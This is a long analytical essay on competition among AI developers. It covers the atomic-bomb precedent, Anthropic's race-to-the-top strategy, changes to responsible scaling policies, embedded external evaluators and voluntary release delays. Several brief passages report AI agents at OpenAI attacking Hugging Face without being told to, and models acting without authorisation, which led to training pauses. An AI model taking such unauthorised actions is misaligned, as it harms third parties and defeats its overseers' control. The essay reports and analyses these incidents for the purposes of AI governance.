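Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt after consulting two fellow refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August. They warned that Germany might build a bomb and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up the uranium committee in response, but it gave the physicists only $6,000 in its first year. American work stayed small until 1941, when British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. The letter therefore did less to bring about the bomb than its fame suggests, although the same fear of Germany motivated many of the scientists who later built the bomb.

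Germany had started its own research in April 1939. Early in 1942, its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to decide the war. In June, the government chose not to attempt one on an industrial scale, and German physicists then worked mainly on a small reactor. They built the last version in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in early 1945, but it never sustained a chain reaction.

The Allies took more than two years to learn this. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany was doing any large-scale work, but General Groves wanted proof. He got it in November, when an American mission hunting for German atomic research found a physicist's papers in newly captured Strasbourg. In the 29 months between the German decision and this discovery, the United States had built nearly all the factories and laboratories that made its bombs.

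It was reasonable for the physicists to join, but they had no plan for what to do if Germany dropped out. When it did, Joseph Rotblat left, his colleagues carried on, and the government used the bomb against Japan instead. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Anyone who joins a race to stop a worse competitor from winning needs a way to find out whether that competitor is still competing, and should decide beforehand what to do if it isn't.

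Secrecy did at least keep the American project from speeding up the German one. An AI company can't join a race in secret for long, because it has to raise money, hire researchers and sell products, and its rivals will react to all of these.

### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Legg had already written about the dangers of superintelligent machines, and in 2011 he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Hassabis has said he always imagined slowing down near the end to study the systems closely, which would require either a long lead or rivals willing to wait. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked it to set up an ethics board.

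The sale put a leading AI laboratory inside one of the world's richest companies, which worried Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. The next month he proposed making safety a central requirement, and they announced OpenAI that December.

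Altman was probably right that Google would keep developing AI even if he did not. But OpenAI could improve on Google only by staying different from it, and it soon needed more money than donors would give. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Its founders also distrusted each other. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that the control he wanted over OpenAI could let him create the kind of AI dictatorship he feared Hassabis might create.

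By 2022 Altman was thinking about how to keep newcomers out. In an October email to OpenAI's board, quoted in Willison (2026), he proposed releasing a model that people could run on their own computers and that would be about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to find funding. A company leading the race might want fewer competitors for safety reasons, but any company might also want fewer competitors to protect its market.

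Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he and his co-founders believed that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. The worry about authoritarian powers resembles Szilard's worry about Germany and has the same weakness, since it gives a reason to stay ahead of a rival but does not show how far ahead is enough.

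### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped to change how their rivals worked, whereas Szilard never expected an American bomb to make German physicists more careful. Amodei (2026) set out the theory behind the founders' hope, which he calls the race to the top, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build it. A company that builds carefully can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, attract the best staff with its good practices so that other companies have to match them, and give the public the risk analyses it needs to oversee the industry. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

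Amodei's most specific evidence concerns hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

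This is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he doesn't name the practices or the rivals that adopted them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Candidates can also judge a published policy far more easily than the care a company takes during a training run, so competition for staff may improve policies more than training.

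Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. A leading company can do more to pull others up, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If a company could get most of the influence from second place, it would have little reason to push the frontier forward to make its example more influential.

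### What rivals have copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which called for stronger safeguards as models gained more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, updated its study of what such policies had in common.

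The order of events suggests that the other companies copied Anthropic, but they had other reasons to act too. The British government asked AI companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. METR had advised Anthropic on its policy and recommended the approach to others. Anthropic probably supplied a template that governments and evaluators then encouraged companies to use. A framework is also easy to publish, and a company can change it later, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

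A promise about outside evaluators is clearer evidence of matching. On 12 September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

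Altman replied the same day, hours later according to ABC Color's *OpenAI respalda la propuesta de Anthropic de ralentizar la IA* (2026). He called the commitment a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote only that Amodei was right.

Anthropic's example surely prompted Altman's promise, because he mentioned it and repeated its terms. He also had his own reasons. In July, AI agents at OpenAI had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to, and OpenAI had already let three outside researchers investigate on site for a total of six days. Like Khrushchev in 1963, Altman was answering a rival's offer when it suited him to accept.

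### How much of the promise survived

The promise proved hard to keep. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open, and on 15 October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun work.

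Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, CNA reported. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may criticise these in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

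OpenAI's version was much weaker. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo got four months and Transluce six weeks. METR was to look for bad behaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

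None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and the company limits which employees they can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if other employees approach Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell the public if OpenAI declines to confirm something. Less than two months earlier, Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that useful testing required access equivalent to an employee's.

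In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to let these groups in, but wrote that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though such checks were a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for such work yet existed and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord makes it harder to tell how much of OpenAI's follow-through came from competition with Anthropic.

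Even full access might not make evaluators independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that banks admit supervisors because governments require it. An evaluator who does similar work beside much better-paid Anthropic staff may soon apply for a job there. Karpf compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose fraud at Enron, an energy company it audited. The right to publish gives evaluators' independence some protection, but they still depend on Anthropic for access to what they study.

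### What another competitor costs

Each of these companies also gave the others another competitor. DeepMind's sale to Google helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Musk founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google responded by merging DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to compete better. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually raises the danger.

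The founders' confidence that they would be more careful is weak evidence that they were. Many people could have considered whether they would do better than the leading laboratories, and those with the highest opinion of their own judgement were the most likely to start a company. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse. Founders who leave also take careful people away from the old company. Anthropic's founders might have restrained OpenAI if they had stayed, although the record of scientists who argued from inside weapons projects gives little reason to count on that.

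Some of the blame Anthropic gets for speeding up the race may be misplaced. The forum post *was anthropic that strategically incompetent* argues that the race to the top failed, but also notes that Anthropic had not released a model when Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Anthropic's products therefore cannot have prompted him to start the company. The post also quotes Mowshowitz asking in June 2024 how much Anthropic had intensified the race beyond what Google and the others would have done anyway.

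The answer had probably changed by late 2026, because Anthropic had taken the lead. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and found that its models had been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI models in research. The measurements show that Anthropic went much faster despite its promise to be careful, but they cover only one company, so they don't show how much it sped up its rivals.

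The public knows about the acceleration because Anthropic let METR study it, which supports Amodei's claim that a careful company can improve outside oversight. But Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said the missing parts were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement). He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

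Mowshowitz objects mainly to the standard that rivals are copying. He considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and argues that the company draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards its safety practices. If he is right about the standard, rivals could copy it perfectly and still build something they cannot control, perhaps sooner than they otherwise would. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to notice in time.

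### How could anyone tell?

Amodei's theory was that a company like Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. Suppose its example cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fraction a, while the extra speed raises it by a fraction b. The world is then safer only if

(1 − a)(1 + b) < 1, which simplifies to b < a/(1 − a).

If Anthropic's example reduces the danger by 20 per cent, the company does more good than harm as long as the extra speed adds less than 25 per cent to the danger that remains. If the example reduces the danger by only 5 per cent, that limit falls to about 5.3 per cent. Nobody knows the size of either effect, but both would leave evidence.

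To estimate the effect on speed, historians would need to know which projects rivals started or hurried because of a competitor's release, and how soon they would have done the same work anyway. Google's plans from before and after ChatGPT would be especially useful. Companies rarely publish such records, but Musk's lawsuit has shown that courts can make them public. The effect may differ by company. OpenAI probably sped up the race more than Anthropic did, because OpenAI entered when DeepMind had few serious competitors, while Anthropic entered later, when at least two strong laboratories were already competing.

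The best evidence that Anthropic has made rivals more careful would be a rival that adopted a practice after Anthropic did, without government pressure, and kept it even when it delayed a valuable product. Rivals' hiring records could show whether candidates' complaints came before changes in policy. Anthropic also rewrote its own policy in 2026. If rivals weakened theirs soon afterwards and cited Anthropic, that would suggest its example influences them a great deal, but toward less care.

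The evaluator promise has met only part of this standard so far. It led OpenAI to publicly match Anthropic within hours, but OpenAI then delivered a limited version that, as far as outsiders know, has not delayed a product. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. The theory would look considerably stronger if the assessors then found a serious problem, published it and caused OpenAI to hold back a model.

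## Should a careful AI company stop if its rivals do not?

Years in advance, OpenAI promised to stop if a careful rival was about to win the race, and Anthropic promised to stop if it could not make its own models safe enough. In 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise with several that depend on what its rivals do, which started a dispute about whether one company stopping alone does any good.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

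In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It said that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

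In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a company that kept this promise would be a follower with no enmity towards the leader. The leader could then take every precaution, unless a less careful team was also close behind. But OpenAI left the judgment of whether a rival was careful enough to itself, and a company that thinks it is the most careful may never find a rival that qualifies.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise as one way OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* notes that the new principles Sam Altman published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman did accept that OpenAI might sometimes have to solve safety problems with governments and other AGI projects before going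 further. He also reserved the right to change course. OpenAI has never publicly applied the 2018 promise to a rival, although Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by late 2026.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic built its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic described the early levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined.

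Anthropic loosened some requirements well before 2026. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a more general argument that a model was far from a dangerous threshold, and it allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three. In May 2025, the month it first used its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users. That may be right, but Anthropic still narrowed a requirement just as it was about to take effect. Even so, complying with the policy led Anthropic to develop better filters for dangerous content.

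Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies end. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help with the hardest safeguards, some of which no company could manage alone, but they had acted slowly. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

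Anthropic said it could have defined the remaining levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic mainly argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic acknowledged that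 it had not yet faced this situation, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This argument against pausing applies only when rivals are both close and careless. Anthropic wrote separate commitments for cases where rivals are far behind or equally careful.

### What Anthropic now promises

These competitor-contingent commitments appear in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July:

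| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
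| General upleveling | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the pace seems likely to keep rising. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a model's effective scale normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

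Anthropic may already be close to this threshold. METR estimates that the company's recent progress has been 1.9 times as fast as before, just short of double, and the plausible range includes values above and below 2. METR may not have measured progress exactly as Anthropic's definition requires, but the company clearly has a lot of room to decide whether its two promises to delay apply yet.

Anthropic's promise for when it leads fits the formal models well, since a longer lead lets a company take more care. But the lead may be too short to matter. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about models its rivals have not released. And the promise ends when a rival catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's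 careful equilibrium, both companies pause at that point, but Anthropic has promised to pause then only if its rivals have strong safety measures.

Under that second promise, Anthropic would hold back only if everyone else did, so a single careless competitor is enough to release it. If a rival adopted the same rule, each company would be waiting for strong evidence that the other was careful, and both could race without breaking their word.

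Appendix A does not commit Anthropic to delay when at least one close rival is careless, which is when the old commitment to pause would have hurt it most. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might pause in other circumstances, and now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve the decision. These requirements would make it harder for Anthropic to go ahead secretly or casually, but would not rule it out.

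### Rivals' exceptions and the June offer

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reserved the right to adjust their safety commitments if rivals were careless. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless all developers use them, and that whether it followed its own framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

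OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's Appendix A differ most when nobody knows how careful a rival is. OpenAI would keep its safeguards until it saw a careless release, while Anthropic could carry on, because it would have to delay only if it had strong evidence that its rivals were careful. OpenAI's version therefore protects better against false alarms about competitors, at least on paper. But either kind of exception can spread carelessness, because each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the next one grounds to do the same.

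Anthropic made a broader offer on 4 June 2026, in an essay about AI that designs its own successors. It wrote that it expected to slow down or stop for a while if the other leading companies verifiably did the same, Lawfare reported. It also warned that others would race ahead if it stopped alone, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to take part.

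Unlike Appendix A, this offer does not require anyone to build a highly capable model first. But it only states what Anthropic expects it would do, and it leaves somebody else to stop first or organise a joint halt. Lawfare asks whether American companies could legally make such an agreement, since competition law restricts deals between rivals.

### Was Anthropic right to drop its promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that Anthropic had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have taken the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", a commitment the company could not later abandon.

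There is a good case for the flexible goals that replaced the pause. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models could do little except chat, but by 2026 they could use computers and complete long tasks on their own. A company that chooses its safeguards years ahead may choose the wrong ones, and then has to waste effort on them or quietly redefine them. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. It hopes the goals will motivate its staff as the old requirements did, and says it will try not to lower them just because it has failed to reach them. But missing a goal does not stop a model's release, so the goals may motivate staff much less than the requirements did.

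In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but thought it had broken promises that people had relied on. He thought this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. In his view, a company suffers consequences for breaking a promise even if it should never have made it. He also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

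The damage could be large in a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, a company should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. A rival that cut its estimate of Anthropic's reliability from 80 to 70 per cent would switch from holding back to racing. Anthropic's June offer depends on this kind of trust.

Karnofsky's defence works better against the charge that Anthropic deceived people than against the charge that it damaged trust. Anthropic had warned that it might abandon the commitment if others did not behave similarly. But when it abandoned the commitment, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and that it had not yet had to choose whether to pause while careless rivals went ahead. It acted because it expected to need that exception. Leaving the commitment in place without meaning to honour it would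 have been worse, because governments and other companies might have relied on it at the most dangerous moment.

### Stopping alone

Some people think a company should stop even if its rivals do not. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop immediately. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London, asked that company only to say that it would stop if the others did.

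The moral argument for stopping alone is that if a company believes its next model could cause a catastrophe, it isn't right to build it just because a competitor would build a similar one. Under the current RSP, Anthropic could publicly report that the absolute risk from its models is significant, and then release them partly because competitors' models are no safer. Someone who rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway will reject this too, especially from a leading company, which is hard to replace.

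Anthropic could reply that its duty is to reduce the danger to the public, and that it can't do this from outside the race. Yet Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and this promise does not depend on what rivals do. The promise is consistent with the argument against a lone pause, because a careful company does little good by staying in the race if care doesn't work. But it shows that the company's objection to stopping depends on confidence in its own methods as well as on its rivals' behaviour. Amodei also thinks a pause would be undesirable because it would delay AI's benefits.

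In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to separate these objections by saying whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei's answer is no, better verification or a law binding his rivals would remove only one of his reasons for continuing.

### Leaving it to the law

Others think regulation would work better than asking one company to stop. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A law would bind careless companies as well as careful ones, and could penalise those that cheated. It could also allow companies to cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientists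 may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

AI companies and their staff increasingly ask for rules. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, had talked to many signers of the employees' statement of July 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that they were worried about the technology but did not want a pause. On 30 November, OpenAI called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. The same day, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He wanted American states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

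However, an American law would not bind China, and President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to it. Amodei wants to reduce this danger by tightening controls on chip exports, and Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. Waiting for a law can also become an excuse, because a company that says only governments can solve the problem still has to decide what to build before they act. Anthropic has sometimes acted without being required to, by admitting outside evaluators and delaying a training run.

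### What the disagreement is really about

Most of these people agree that a joint slowdown would be better than a lone one. Their views on stopping alone depend largely on three estimates that nobody has been able to make with confidence.

One consideration is how much a lone halt would delay the field. Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous capability in 21 months and its closest rival in 24. If the leader stops permanently and the rival continues at the same speed, the capability arrives three months later. With less competition, the rival might slow to 90 per cent of its earlier speed and take 26.7 months, which would make the delay almost six months. But the rival might also hire the leader's researchers and win its customers. If that made it 10 per cent faster, it would take 21.8 months, and the delay would be less than one month. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat when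 one company does, but the model does not specify how many researchers would change employers.

A halt's effect on governments could matter more than those few months. Anthropic once hoped that announcing when its models crossed a threshold would persuade governments to act, and was disappointed. But it never combined such an announcement with a halt, which would have been much stronger evidence that it believed its own warnings. Berg's group of biologists paused their experiments in 1974, and the US government had rules in place two years later. But the biologists had no products to lose and no foreign power to fear. Officials who worry mainly about China might respond to a halt at one company by helping the others go faster.

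Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if governments impose a common rule and 20 per cent if they do not, and that there is a 30 per cent chance of a rule. The overall risk is then 15.5 per cent. If a careful company stops, the risk without a rule rises to 22 per cent, because the remaining developers are less careful. Stopping then reduces the overall risk only if it persuades governments enough to raise the chance of a rule from 30 per cent to more than about 38 per cent. If losing the careful company would instead raise the risk without a rule to 30 per cent, the chance of a rule would have to exceed 58 per cent. The case for stopping is therefore stronger if the company's safety work matters little and governments are waiting for a signal to act.

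People also disagree about how much safety work a halt would destroy. OpenAI has said that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models, and Anthropic expects to lose the ability to do this research if it falls behind. Yet Amodei has described current models as an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. If so, a company that stopped training larger models would still have plenty to study, as long as it could pay for the research.

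A company that stopped would find its safety research gradually becoming less useful as other companies built more advanced systems. Amodei compares trying to solve the alignment problem using the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A lone pause of a few months would therefore sacrifice much less safety research than a permanent halt, which makes Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise weaker against a short pause. The 2023 commitment was to a temporary pause, but it had no time limit, so Anthropic could have been stuck for as long as it lacked the necessary safeguards.

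## What happened when AI companies held back on their own?

No leading AI company has stopped for good, but several have held back a finished model or put off training the next one. These delays lasted from a few days to about a year, and they show how rivals behave when one company slows down by itself.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse it. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

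OpenAI gave up very little, since it had no product to sell. Some researchers complained that it was exaggerating the danger to win publicity and that they could not check its results. In August two computer science graduates published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built one and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. As with the fission research of 1939, one person's decision not to publish could not stop others from publishing. The staged release gained about six months, and nobody knows whether it prevented any harm.

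Anthropic gave up much more in 2022. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up a race. On 30 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

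OpenAI could not respond to this restraint, because Anthropic had not announced it. OpenAI's managers had reportedly heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and they hurried ChatGPT out partly to be first. A rival cannot easily tell a company that is quietly withholding a finished product from one that is about to launch it. Anthropic's decision therefore delayed the boom in chatbots by several months at most, and probably helped OpenAI win most ordinary users. Anthropic later grew mainly by selling to businesses.

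Shorter delays followed as companies began to test models for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was then closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he held the model back for almost a week of tests. The tests showed the model was less capable than his staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei called the decision painful even though the delay lasted only a few days, which suggests the company was under heavy pressure.

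That summer OpenAI twice postponed a model that anyone would be able to download and run. Altman pointed out that a company cannot take back such a model after releasing it. Liberal.gr's *OpenAI* reported that on the day of the second postponement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a free model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. Developers who did not want to wait for OpenAI could use Kimi K2 instead, though Moonshot was not reacting to the delay. OpenAI released its own model in August.

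### Who took the Pentagon's work

Early in 2026 Anthropic held back in a different way, by refusing to let a customer use its models for certain purposes. The US Department of Defense had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the department's classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without a human decision. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

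Amodei refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a judge in California temporarily blocked the label, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version. The government also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026).

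OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the deadline, and xAI had already accepted the department's terms. Altman said OpenAI's agreement protected the same two limits, but OpenAI had accepted the wording about lawful purposes and relied on existing law and its own technical controls to enforce the limits. After heavy criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added clearer language about surveillance.

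The department lost very little, because it could replace Claude with models that were about as good. George the chemist faced a similar situation. But because Anthropic refused publicly, OpenAI had to explain what it would and would not allow, and it then tightened its contract. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Anthropic's own contract was a small part of its business, but the label threatened far more, since it could have driven away any company that also worked for the military. On the other hand, Claude briefly became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

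### Keeping Mythos from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use.

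OpenAI partly copied this approach. A week later it offered a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work, but only to defenders it had vetted. On 23 April it began selling a newer model, GPT-5.5, to ordinary customers, with safeguards against misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos in hacking tests. Anthropic still kept Mythos from general release for months, but its partners' head start over everyone else ended much sooner, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

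It is hard to judge how much Anthropic lost by holding back. It gave up sales, but some observers suspected that it lacked the computing power to serve many more customers anyway. It could also keep using Mythos in its own research, and a company that does this while withholding the model from the public may even lengthen its lead. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse of that model, but slowing the race also requires companies to hold back in their internal work.

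### OpenAI pauses and Anthropic carries on

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from graded results. The pause and a second one in September followed incidents in which OpenAI's models had acted without authorisation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability it classes as critical.

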